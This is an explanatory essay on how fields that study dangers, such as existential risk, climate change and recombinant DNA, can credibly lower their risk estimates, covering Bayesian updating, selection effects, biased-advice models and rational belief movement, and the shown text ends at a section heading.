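# How research communities that study a danger can credibly lower their estimates of it

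## Why is it hard for a field to say that a danger is smaller than it thought?

Some research communities form around a danger. Astronomers look for asteroids that could hit the Earth, biologists study what engineered viruses could do if they escaped, and a newer group studies existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Part of their work is telling everyone else how large the danger is. When evidence suggests that it is smaller than they had said, they should say so, just as they should when it looks larger. A downward revision is a public statement that a risk is lower than the same person, group or field said before. Some fields make these revisions within days, but in others they are rare, and outsiders start to wonder whether the members believe their own figures.

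A hypothetical researcher has spent eight years studying one such danger. Her salary comes from a foundation that exists to reduce it. Her best-known paper put the chance of catastrophe this century at 20%, most of her friends are colleagues, and journalists call her because she is worried. After reviewing some new results, she thinks the chance is nearer 2%. If she publishes, the foundation may move its money, some colleagues will think she has lost her nerve, and a politician who never wanted any safeguards will quote her. Probably nobody will notice for years if she keeps quiet. She might also be wrong, so she has a respectable reason to wait for more data, which can take a long time.

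### What has become smaller

A risk estimate is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, that a specified harm will happen by a specified date, such as "a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100." "This technology is dangerous" is not a risk estimate because it gives no probability, specific harm or date. Without the harm and the date, nobody can tell whether a later figure is lower or answers a different question.

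Even a proper estimate can shrink in more than one way. The best guess can fall, the upper bound (the highest value the researcher still takes seriously) can fall, or people can lose confidence that the worst case is possible at all. These can change separately, and climate science had a clear example in 2026, though it involved degrees of warming rather than probabilities. For over a decade, many studies had used a scenario called RCP8.5, in which the world burns five times as much coal by 2100. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the next scenarios for climate modellers and left out emissions that high. They said such emissions "have become implausible" given cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends.

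In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) give a best estimate of 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, about 0.7°C less than the average of roughly 3.5°C in older scenarios without new climate policy. Warming in the top scenario fell further, from roughly 4.5°C to 3.3°C. But even under current policies, there is still about a 2% chance of 4°C or more, because the climate may respond more strongly to emissions than it does in the middle model run.

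It is easy to confuse the worst case with the middle of the range. Ted Nordhaus, co-founder of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favours nuclear power and other technological fixes, wrote in *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* (2025) that most estimates now put even the worst case for 2100 at no more than 3°C of warming. In the 2026 figures, 3°C is close to the middle of the range.

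A single probability can also hide how much anyone knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) splits an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will come, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, with the three adding up to one. Suppose one expert has 0.25 for catastrophe, 0.75 against and no ignorance, while another has 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. Both would give a probability of 25%, because the ratio of for to against is one to three in each case. But catastrophe is only 0.25 plausible for the first expert and 0.997 plausible (0.001 plus 0.996) for the second. An expert could therefore learn a great deal and come to find catastrophe far less plausible, yet still report 25%.

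### How far evidence should move the number

The arithmetic is short, and easiest in odds. Odds set the chance that something will happen against the chance that it won't, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose the researcher's new result had a 5% chance of turning up if the catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 5/60, or 1/12. Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 1/12 gives odds of 1 to 48, or a probability of about 2%.

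If the experiment had not produced that result, the ratio would have been 95/40, or about 2.4, and her estimate would have risen from 20% to about 37%. Any test that can lower an estimate must also be able to raise it. Someone who thinks a test could move their estimate in only one direction, whether up or down, isn't following the rule.

Most real disagreements are about the two probabilities that go into the ratio. A colleague may honestly think that the result was 60% likely either way, which makes the ratio 1 and leaves the estimate at 20%. But a researcher who does not want to change the estimate can also nearly always find a reason to put the ratio close to 1, so the pressures described below are hard to detect from outside.

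### Four things that get in the way

Money and careers are the obvious obstacle. Nordhaus argues that an academic, think-tank analyst or foundation officer on the political left has nothing to gain from questioning whether climate change threatens human survival. "It's a good way to lose friends or even your job," he writes, and it won't help with the next grant. But his own institute makes its living partly by saying that others are too alarmed, and he gives no count of people who actually lost jobs. Rice (2025), in *Getting climate risk wrong*, answered that people also get praised for changing their minds, and doubted that Nordhaus had ever been much of a catastrophist. They can both be right. A convert may do well if a new audience is waiting, but a researcher who lowers an estimate and wants to stay in the same field, with the same funder, has no such audience.

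Group loyalty can also discourage lower estimates, though less visibly. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere described a dispute among people who worry about AI over estimating the risk by breaking the catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities. This method tends to give lower figures, and a well-known member of the community had argued that it is biased. Sempere wanted to give some weight to that objection and some to the possibility that the catastrophe really does require many steps. He felt pressure in his circle to simply accept the objection and move on. He shared the community's worry, putting the chance of doom at around 10%, but conceded that he may be arguing with a worldview from 2016–2019 that nobody holds any more.

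Researchers also fear that people who want no safeguards at all will use a lower estimate to argue their case. This happened in May 2026, when Donald Trump posted, weeks after the new climate scenarios appeared, that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) explained that the committee he presumably meant, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), had neither made the old scenario nor withdrawn it, and that the scenario was never a forecast. Trump's post also left out that the new set had lost its most hopeful futures, so that none of its scenarios now keeps warming to 1.5°C without a significant overshoot.

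Silence probably would not have helped. The White House had attacked RCP8.5 in an executive order a year before the correction, and it could do so because some research papers had presented that high-end scenario as "business as usual". Much of the criticism relied on this earlier overstatement, and the correction only drew attention to it.

The last obstacle is that many decent people believe missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They are often right. A household loses a minute when its smoke detector goes off over burnt toast, but it may lose everything if the detector stays silent in a fire. That difference matters when deciding what to do about a danger, but it is not a reason to state a higher probability.

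### Estimating low and acting with caution

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a safeguard that reliably prevents it. The safeguard is worth having whenever the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.1%, so a researcher who lowers her estimate from 20% to 2% can still call for it. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* argues similarly that nobody needs to know exactly how dangerous three or four degrees of warming would be in order to start cutting emissions. Hausfather and his co-authors likewise say that the case for limiting warming never depended on comparing it with a 5°C future.

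If the safeguard costs 50 units and the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, the safeguard is worth buying only if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. Lowering the estimate from 20% to 2% should then reverse the decision, and this is when the temptation to keep the higher number is strongest. Someone who thinks the loss would be greater than 1,000 units can argue that openly. If they inflate the probability instead, the decision-maker will count the extra severity twice, once in the probability and again when weighing the loss. The inflated probability will also distort comparisons with every other danger that competes for the same money.

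### Who is left to answer

Even if every researcher updates honestly and says so, the field's estimate may not appear to change. Outsiders usually see that estimate as the average view of the field's members or the view of the best-known ones. When people join or leave the field according to what they believe, this selection effect distorts the estimate.

Suppose ten researchers each put the probability of a danger at 20%. New evidence then arrives with a likelihood ratio of 1/12. Five find it convincing and lower their estimates to 2%, while the other five think it tells them nothing and stay at 20%. The average estimate is now 11%. But the five who lowered their estimates see less point in the work and leave for other jobs. A journalist who surveys the field finds five people, all at 20%, and reports that nothing has changed. If the field then hires five replacements who applied because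 they also think the probability is about 20%, it has ten researchers again and appears unanimous.

A field's average estimate can hide a fall in concern if people who stop worrying leave. Suppose ten researchers each put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and new evidence convinces five of them that it is less likely. If the evidence is 12 times more probable given no catastrophe, those five drop to about 2%. If they then leave the field, the average among those who remain is still 20%. Had the evidence been equally strong in the other direction, the five would have risen to 75% and stayed, and the average would have risen to 47.5%. The average therefore reflects the rise but not the fall, even though everyone reports their estimate accurately. Real departures are surely less tidy than this, but the average will still be biased upwards wherever people who stop worrying are more likely to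 leave.

Selection also affects which arguments get developed. Sempere quotes a fellow forecaster's remark that someone who first reacts to the case for AI risk by thinking the chance can't be above one in a million is unlikely to spend years as a dissident inside the field. Such people do something else, so the worried side ends up with a polished answer to every common objection, while the best version of the sceptical case never gets written. The same forecaster added that this doesn't make the worried side wrong, since defenders of evolution also built up many replies to creationists and were right. But selection does make agreement within the field weaker evidence than it looks.

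Researchers can partly check whether unworried people are missing from their surveys. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, considered whether such people had dropped out of its 2023 survey, in which the median answer to both questions about extinction was 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* works through a bad case, in which the least concerned 5% of respondents quit before the end and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the second question. Both medians would still be 5%. This settles the concern about people who quit the survey, but not about people who never entered the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that selection happens there too, because people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to enter the field.

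### Pressure in the other direction

The pressures described so far push estimates up, but there is a serious argument that in at least one field the pressure goes the other way. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared past projections with what happened and concluded that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama". In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. In 2007 the panel projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. That range left out any rapid change in how the polar ice sheets flow, because the panel had no model of this that it trusted. Within a few years some individual scientists were publishing figures of up to two metres.

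Scientists are cautious about alarming claims partly because they fear attack. In January 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole might open that spring. The late winter was warm and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said there would be no more press releases until there was "a complete story to tell". (A severe Arctic hole did open in 2011.) But Brysse and colleagues think this caution has a more basic cause than politics. Scientists value restraint and demand stronger evidence for claims that sound sensational. Many geologists, for example, resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed off the dinosaurs, even though no industry had a stake in the question.

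The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called this evidence "weak tea". He thinks the examples show a preference for what scientists can calculate over what they can only describe, and he points to colleagues who were quite happy to be dramatic, such as those who predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve. The dinosaur case is also weak because the meteorite turned out to be real, and such lists leave out the dramatic ideas that geologists were right to ignore. Still, the sea-level shortfall did happen, whatever caused it, and it shows that nobody can tell from a field's incentives alone whether it overstates or understates a danger. A large committee that must agree on every sentence may well understate a danger that a small, self-selected group of enthusiasts overstates.

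Companies that sell the dangerous thing have a commercial interest in a low estimate, just as institutes funded to study it benefit from a high one. After the IPCC's 1995 report attributed global warming to human activity, the fossil-fuel industry attacked Ben Santer, lead author of the relevant chapter. One contributor to the panel's reports told Brysse that the episode had made later authors much more cautious. Commercial interest also makes honest downward revisions harder to trust, because a researcher who announces a lower number now sounds like the people who were paid to announce one. But funding is a poor guide to any single result. British Petroleum, for example, helped pay for Brysse's work on the paper that found climate scientists too timid.

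Leaders of a field fear that lowering an estimate will lose them money, members, trust or the ability to warn again. Money and members can go within a year of a downward revision. Trust and the ability to warn tend to go later, and for the opposite reason, when a high estimate proves wrong in public, as NASA's did. For an institute with two years of funding, the early losses matter much more. Lowering an estimate is also harder for people who have no other work to do. The molecular biologists who came to think in the 1970s that recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, was safer than they had feared could go back to their experiments. An institute that studies only the danger has no such work to return to, and its director has to decide based on the harm she expects from admitting an error, whatever the harm later turns out to be.

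## What makes a lower estimate believable?

Researchers who lower their estimate of a danger can lose money and friends. This keeps some of them quiet, but it makes the others easier to believe, because a listener can reasonably suppose that they had a strong reason to speak. Their claim is a statement against interest, which is more informative than the same claim from someone who gains by it. A listener can also check the history of the estimate, because honest updating rules out some patterns of change.

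### Two advisers who both say "low"

Suppose a minister must decide whether to relax the safety rules on a new technology, and she thinks the risk is as likely to be high as low. One adviser has warned about the technology for years and is slow to call anything safe. He says "low" 40% of the time when the risk is low and 5% of the time when it is high. Another adviser, who gains from loose rules, says "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high.

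If the worried adviser says "low", the likelihood ratio is 5/40, so the minister's even odds become 1 to 8 and her probability of high risk falls from 50% to 11%. If the other adviser says "low", the ratio is 70/95 and her probability falls only to 42%. The table also includes a neutral adviser, who is right 80% of the time whether the risk is high or low.

| Adviser | Says "low" when risk is low | Says "low" when risk is high | Chance of high risk after "low" | Chance of high risk after "high" |
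|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined to alarm | 40% | 5% | 11% | 61% |
| Gains from loose rules | 95% | 70% | 42% | 86% |
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

The last two columns trade off against each other. A listener who gives great weight to the worried adviser's "low" has to give little weight to his "high", because that adviser says "high" most of the time anyway. Conversely, if the adviser who gains from loose rules ever says "high", the minister should be alarmed.

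The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that a rational decision-maker may do well to seek biased advice, even when neutral advice is just as easy to get. Using the figures in the table, suppose the minister will relax the rules only if she puts the chance of high risk below 15%. The neutral adviser can move her estimate to 20% or 80%, and she keeps the rules in both cases, so the advice is no use to her. The worried adviser is right less often (about 68% of the time), but when he says the risk is low, her estimate falls to 11% and she relaxes the rules. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied Calvert's idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of trouble in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

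This has a limit. In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), a leader can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less informed one who shares her aims, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the adviser who shares her aims, because that keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she drops the informed one instead.

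Harm to the speaker is not enough by itself, either. A researcher who has quarrelled with all his colleagues might have a 5% chance of saying "low" whether the risk is low or high. He would suffer the full consequences of saying it, but the ratio would be 5/5 and the minister would learn nothing. A statement against interest is informative only if people are more willing to make it when it is true.

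The rates in the table are also invented, and in real cases nobody can observe how often an adviser would have said "low" in worlds that never happened. If the minister thinks the worried adviser would say "low" in 20% of high-risk worlds rather than 5%, hearing it from him lowers her estimate only to 33%. So "even he admits it" is a reasonable argument, but its strength depends on a number the listener has to guess.

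### When the adviser gets a new job

Suppose the worried adviser takes a job at a company that sells the technology, and then says the risk is low. His record of warnings hasn't changed, but he now has the same incentives as the adviser who gains from loose rules. If he also reports risk the way that adviser does, the minister's estimate after hearing "low" is 42%, not 11%.

Even a suspicion that he has already been promised such a job makes his answer much less convincing. If the minister thinks there is a 10% chance of this, she should expect him to say "low" in 45.5% of cases where the risk is low and 11.5% of cases where it is high. Her estimate then falls only to 20%, so she keeps the rules. If she thinks the chance is 50%, her estimate falls only to 36%.

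The new interest could also be a book deal or an admiring new audience, which would have the same effect as a salary. This is why a lower estimate from the public convert discussed earlier is harder to interpret than one from someone who stays where they were. Some speakers have mixed interests from the start. The biologists who lowered their estimate of the danger of recombinant DNA, for example, also wanted looser rules for their own experiments.

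Chung and Harbaugh concluded from a laboratory test of biased advice that disclosing an expert's incentives can improve communication but doesn't guarantee unbiased advice. Listeners partly discounted the biased advice, and most advisers were somewhat reluctant to lie.

### What an adviser can say when talk is free

The minister's advisers could only say "low" or "high". Giving them a finer scale may not help. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), an informed sender reports to a receiver whose interests differ somewhat from her own, and she faces no direct penalty for what she says. She ends up reporting only which of several bands the truth lies in.

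Suppose the true figure for some danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and an adviser who knows it wants the listener to believe a figure 10 points higher. If the listener takes exact figures at face value, the adviser will add 10 points. The listener will learn to subtract them, so the adviser will add more, and soon the figures will be uninformative. The adviser can still convey something by choosing between two words, "low" for below 30% and "high" for above it. The listener then assumes the middle of the band, 15% or 65%. If the truth is exactly 30%, the adviser wants the listener to believe 40%, which is 25 points from either assumption, so she has no reason to prefer one word. If the truth is below 30%, "low" brings the listener closer to the figure the adviser wants, and if it is above 30%, "high" does.

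The alarm-inclined adviser's "low" covers only 30 points while her "high" covers 70, so again she tells the listener more when her report goes against her lean. If she wants to exaggerate by only 2 points, she can use up to five bands, the lowest just 4 points wide. If she wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, she can't convey anything. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, under their assumptions, messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. A figure of 3.7% from an adviser with a known lean may therefore be no more informative than the word "low", unless she can show how she reached it.

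### Honest advisers who fear looking biased

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants. But the listener suspects that she might be biased in one known direction, and she will have more advice to give later.

To apply his formulas to a lower risk estimate, suppose the listener is 80% sure that an adviser is honest. An honest adviser reads the evidence correctly three times out of four and reports what she finds, while a biased one always says "low". If the adviser says "low" and turns out to be right, the listener's trust in her still falls from 80% to 75%, because a biased adviser would also have said "low". If she turns out to be wrong, trust falls to 50%. If she says "high", trust rises to 100% whether or not she is right, because a biased adviser would never say it.

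An honest adviser who has found that the risk is low therefore has a reason to say "high". She may only want people to still listen to her next year, when the decision could matter more. But listeners can work this out, and if the later decisions are important enough compared with the present one, they learn nothing from her message.

The problem is worse for a researcher in a field built around a danger, because her two audiences have opposite suspicions. Saying "high" protects her among colleagues, who watch for people who no longer take the danger seriously enough, while saying "low" makes her look independent to outsiders, who watch for alarmists. She might even lower an estimate she cares little about so that outsiders believe her about one she cares about more. The biased advisers in Morris's model sometimes say the unexpected thing now in order to be trusted later, when their reputation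 is middling and later decisions matter more to them. A small concession from a known alarmist is therefore weaker evidence than the 11% in the table suggests.

Morris also considers listeners who think an adviser is equally likely to be biased in either direction. An honest adviser can then tell the truth if there are only two possible messages, but on a finer scale, advisers' messages cluster in the middle. A researcher may sometimes give a cautious estimate of 5% or 10% so that neither side calls her biased.

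The problem largely disappears if the adviser can later prove what she saw. Morris's result applies to "soft" information, meaning an expert's judgement that nobody else can inspect. If the lower estimate comes from an experiment that hostile researchers can repeat, the listener has much less reason to question the adviser's motives.

### Careers and changes of mind

People also want to look clever, which can distort how they revise their estimates. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who wants to seem a fast learner. Early on he exaggerates his own information and changes his investments too much. Later he becomes unwilling to change them when new information arrives. If researchers behave like this, listeners should discount a dramatic revision by a newcomer and give extra weight to one by a professor who has defended the higher number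 for twenty years. They should also expect professors to revise less often than the evidence warrants.

A field's agreement can become worthless as evidence for a similar reason. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied experts who want to look well informed and speak one after another. Once the shared belief is strong enough, each new expert leans towards it and conveys no new information, so learning stops while the question is still open. The twentieth expert to endorse a field's estimate may therefore have added no evidence for it, whether the estimate is reassuring or alarming.

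### Why nobody can plan to become less worried

So far the evidence has been a single announcement. A series of estimates offers another check, because of a rule that follows from the definition of probability. Suppose a test can give result A or result B. Every world in which the catastrophe happens is a world with A or a world with B, so the chance of catastrophe is the sum of those two parts:

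today's estimate = (chance of A × estimate after A) + (chance of B × estimate after B)

Today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates expected tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Statisticians call this the law of total expectation, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) named it *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in an essay of that title. The minister's estimates follow the same rule. She expects the worried adviser to say "low" 22.5% of the time, which would lower her estimate to 11%, and "high" 77.5% of the time, which would raise it to 61%. The weighted average is the 50% she started with.

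Yudkowsky's main example comes from a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. A wicked life counted as proof of the accused's guilt, but so did a good one, since witches were thought to try to seem virtuous. Each inference could sound reasonable alone, but Spee could see the fault because he had watched people make both. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a claim that the absence of sabotage was evidence for a secret Japanese-American fifth column. Anyone who believed that had to accept that sabotage would have been evidence against one.

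The same mistake is easy to make about modern dangers, and anyone who makes it can't learn anything from accidents. A researcher may say that an accident shows how dangerous a technology is, but that ten years without one show only that the danger is hidden. Someone who dismisses the danger may say that a decade without accidents shows the technology is safe, but that an accident shows the safeguards caught the problem.

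Although the average of a researcher's possible future estimates must equal her current one, she can often predict which way her estimate will move. Suppose she is at 20% and is about to run a test that will leave her at either 22% or 5%. For the average to be 20%, the small rise must have a probability of about 88% (15/17) and the large fall about 12%. She can honestly say that she will probably be slightly more worried next month. Asteroid impact probabilities often rise like this before they fall to almost zero.

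In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to his own estimate. He had earlier put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied that if such AI arrived, he would put the danger at about 8%. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that if he faced such a machine, so he concluded that 5% was too low. The same reasoning can also lower an estimate. He wrote that if his future self looked at the new systems and was less scared, he should count that as evidence too.

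A person can have good reasons not to trust a future reaction, though. Carlsmith's example is someone with a fear of flying who knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane. That shouldn't make her raise her estimate now. A researcher who expects to feel calmer after a few years in a comfortable industry job has the same reason not to lower hers.

### How far and how often

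The rule also limits how likely people can think a large rise in their own estimate is. As Carlsmith points out, nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-*x* chance that their estimate will rise to *x* times its present value. Someone at 2% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 20%. Holding a very low estimate therefore requires strong confidence that later evidence won't raise it to a much higher level. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the chance of catastrophe from AI at one in five million. Carlsmith notes that anyone with this estimate must think there is at most a 1-in-10,000 chance that later evidence will raise it above 0.2%.

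A large fall in an estimate can be much more likely than a large rise. A researcher whose estimate is 20% could honestly give a probability of up to 82% that it will one day fall to 2% or lower, provided that the other 18% is the chance of learning that the catastrophe is certain. So a long run of falling estimates doesn't prove that the earlier ones were dishonest. Their honesty depends on whether the researcher also gave enough probability to a large rise.

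Sometimes an estimate falls only because less time remains before the date it covers, although nobody has learned anything about the danger. A reader of Carlsmith's essay imagined a 1% chance of disaster every year until 2050, and none after that. With 24 years to go, the chance of disaster by 2050 is 21.4%. After one year without disaster it is 20.6%, and after ten it is 13.1%. The estimate for the same harm and date has fallen, but the assumed risk is still 1% a year. Anyone who wants credit for a downward revision should say how much of it comes from the passage of time.

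Upper bounds don't follow the averaging rule either, and they tend to fall as evidence arrives. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives an example. An analyst doesn't know the failure rate of some process, thinks it is most likely near 50%, and plans to watch two trials. There is a 30% chance of two failures, a 40% chance of one and a 30% chance of none, and her best guess would become 67%, 50% or 33%. These average 50%, as they must. She starts out 95% sure that the rate is below 86%, and that bound would become 92%, 81% or 66%, which average 80%. She can honestly predict that her upper bound will probably fall, though she can't predict whether her best guess will rise or fall.

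The rule also applies only to what a person expects of her own estimates. *Information Validates the Prior* proves that when two people start from different estimates, each can expect good evidence to bring the other closer to her own view. Take the researcher from the previous section, who puts the danger at 20% and whose test will leave her at 2% or 37%. She gives the reassuring result a 49% chance, so she expects to stay at 20% on average. A sceptic who puts the danger at 2% gives the reassuring result a 59% chance, and so expects the researcher to end at 16.5% on average. It is therefore reasonable for the sceptic to predict that the field will lower its estimate, and for the field to wait for the test before doing so.

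### A test of how much an estimate moves

People can satisfy the averaging rule in one step and still change their minds too much or too little over the years. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) found a way to check for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in the estimate. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimate, which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If someone updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

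Let *p* be today's estimate and *q* tomorrow's, which must average *p*. The expected squared change is then the average of *q*² minus *p*². The expected fall in uncertainty is (*p* − *p*²) minus the average of (*q* − *q*²). Since *q* averages *p*, this is also the average of *q*² minus *p*².

A test might move an estimate from 20% to either 30% or 10%, with equal chances. The estimate changes by 0.1 either way, so the squared movement is 0.01. Uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and ends at 0.21 or 0.09, which average 0.15. The expected fall in uncertainty is therefore 0.01, which equals the squared movement, as it should. But the two are equal only on average. Uncertainty rises by 0.05 if the estimate goes to 30% and falls by 0.07 if it goes to 10%. This is a serious difficulty for a field that has only one danger and one history.

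Suppose a field starts at 20% and keeps updating until everybody knows whether the catastrophe happened. Its expected total movement is 0.16, equivalent to sixteen changes of ten points each. A particular history can easily exceed that by luck. Under Augenblick and Rabin's bound, movement would have to exceed about 2.18, or more than 200 ten-point changes, before an outsider could reject the hypothesis that the field updated correctly at the usual 5% level. They think their bound is too cautious, but even a much tighter one would be of little use for testing a field that revises its estimate once a year.

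Checking for a specific pattern can reveal a problem that the movement test would miss. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that someone whose estimate is 20% should give less than a 0.5% chance to it rising to 30% and falling back ten times in a row. The total movement would be only 0.2, barely above the expected 0.16. But the 0.5% applies only if the critic chose those two levels before looking at the record, because someone who searches afterwards can find something unlikely in nearly any history.

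The test is even worse at detecting a field whose estimates move too little. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no single history of estimates can show too little movement with reasonable confidence, since some honest learners see only a long series of tiny reassurances. The test also misses a researcher who ignores evidence. If she reads nothing and stays at 20% for ten years, she has zero movement and zero fall in uncertainty, so she passes perfectly. The theory describes one person's beliefs, so it doesn't cover a field's average, which the selection effect can also move.

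The test becomes useful when applied to many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters, who updated their probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters changed their probabilities 20% more than their falling uncertainty justified, and those who made large changes on one question tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market moved by almost exactly the justified amount once the researchers removed high-frequency noise.

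But an average can hide errors that cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in market data that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A field with this habit would overreact to every minor paper and hardly revise its estimate after a decisive one, yet its total revision could look normal.

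As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when total movement across all the questions is at least 3. That would take about nineteen separate questions that each start at 20% and run until the answer is known. Nobody can get nineteen answers about human extinction, but a researcher could get them from smaller questions about the same danger, such as whether a given experiment will succeed by next year. Outsiders could then see how she changes her mind.

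## How did biologists lower their estimate of the danger of recombinant DNA?

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked their colleagues around the world to stop doing certain experiments with recombinant DNA. In January 1979 Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who had led them, told a senator that he no longer thought their fears justified. Much of the evidence that changed his mind was good. But the change also let biologists get on with their work, as they wanted, and Berg began drafting a public reversal before anyone had published the main experiment meant to test the danger.

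The precautions that biologists demanded showed how worried they were, and outsiders read looser precautions as a lower estimate of the danger. Nobody gave an explicit estimate with a probability and a date. Precautions are only a rough guide to how dangerous people think something is, because people also relax rules that are merely expensive or annoying.

### What they were afraid of

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist takes a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, cuts it open with an enzyme and inserts a piece of DNA from another species. The biologist then puts the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece every time it divides. Talbot explained in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that this piece is usually one gene or less, in a cell that already has thousands. The cell is still a bacterium, and less than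 a thousandth of its DNA is foreign.

In 1971 Berg's laboratory was preparing to work with the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Part of the plan was to put the DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and that biologists used in many experiments. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. The worry, as Time's *Doomsday* later put it, was that altered bacteria might plant a "slow-ticking cancer time bomb" in people. Berg postponed the *E. coli* part of the work.

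Some evidence about SV40 was already reassuring. The virus had contaminated polio vaccine in the late 1950s, and several million people had received the contaminated vaccine. In January 1973, scientists at a meeting on laboratory hazards found no sign that cancer had become more common among these people, though they wanted a fuller search. But that evidence concerned the whole virus, and nobody had similar experience with its genes inside a gut bacterium.

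Over the next year, new enzymes made it much easier to join DNA from different species. The 1974 letter asked scientists to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter also called for an international meeting and for a safety committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American research. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the pause.

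### The experts who were missing at Asilomar

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to restart recombinant DNA research. Most were leading molecular biologists, many of whom knew fairly little about disease. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked the members of one expert panel to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little.

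When biologists set their estimate high, they already had some of the evidence that later lowered it. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had brought evidence to the meeting suggesting that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass its DNA loops to other gut bacteria. The panel's long report also included calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but the debate moved too fast for people to think them through. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later that year, says similar reasoning did not lead scientists to dismiss this hazard until 1977.

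At one point James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the pause. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately stood up and asked what had changed in six months. Anyone who lowers an estimate should be asked the same question. Watson may have been right about the danger, but a person who has learned nothing new should explain why the earlier estimate was wrong.

Donald Brown's working group described three ways animal genes in bacteria could do harm. The gene might make a poison, it might make the bacterium more virulent or let it live in new places, or the DNA might get into the cells of a plant or animal. The group had almost no data on how likely any of these was, and the experiments that could supply the data were themselves suspected of being dangerous.

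The organisers spent the last night of the meeting writing a statement that allowed most work to resume with precautions matched to the supposed danger, and they needed agreement on it by noon the next day. Only four or five people voted against it. They included Watson and Stanley Cohen, another signer of the 1974 letter, who protested that he could not support a text he had not seen. The virologist Andrew Lewis had dissented because he wanted stricter limits, with no splicing of animal-virus DNA until safer carriers for it existed.

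NIH turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned each of the others a physical and a biological level of protection. The physical levels ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, in which scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. The biological levels depended on how weak the bacteria were. EK1 meant ordinary K-12, EK2 meant a version so weakened that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required feeding tests in animals to confirm the weakness.

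### A feeble bacterium

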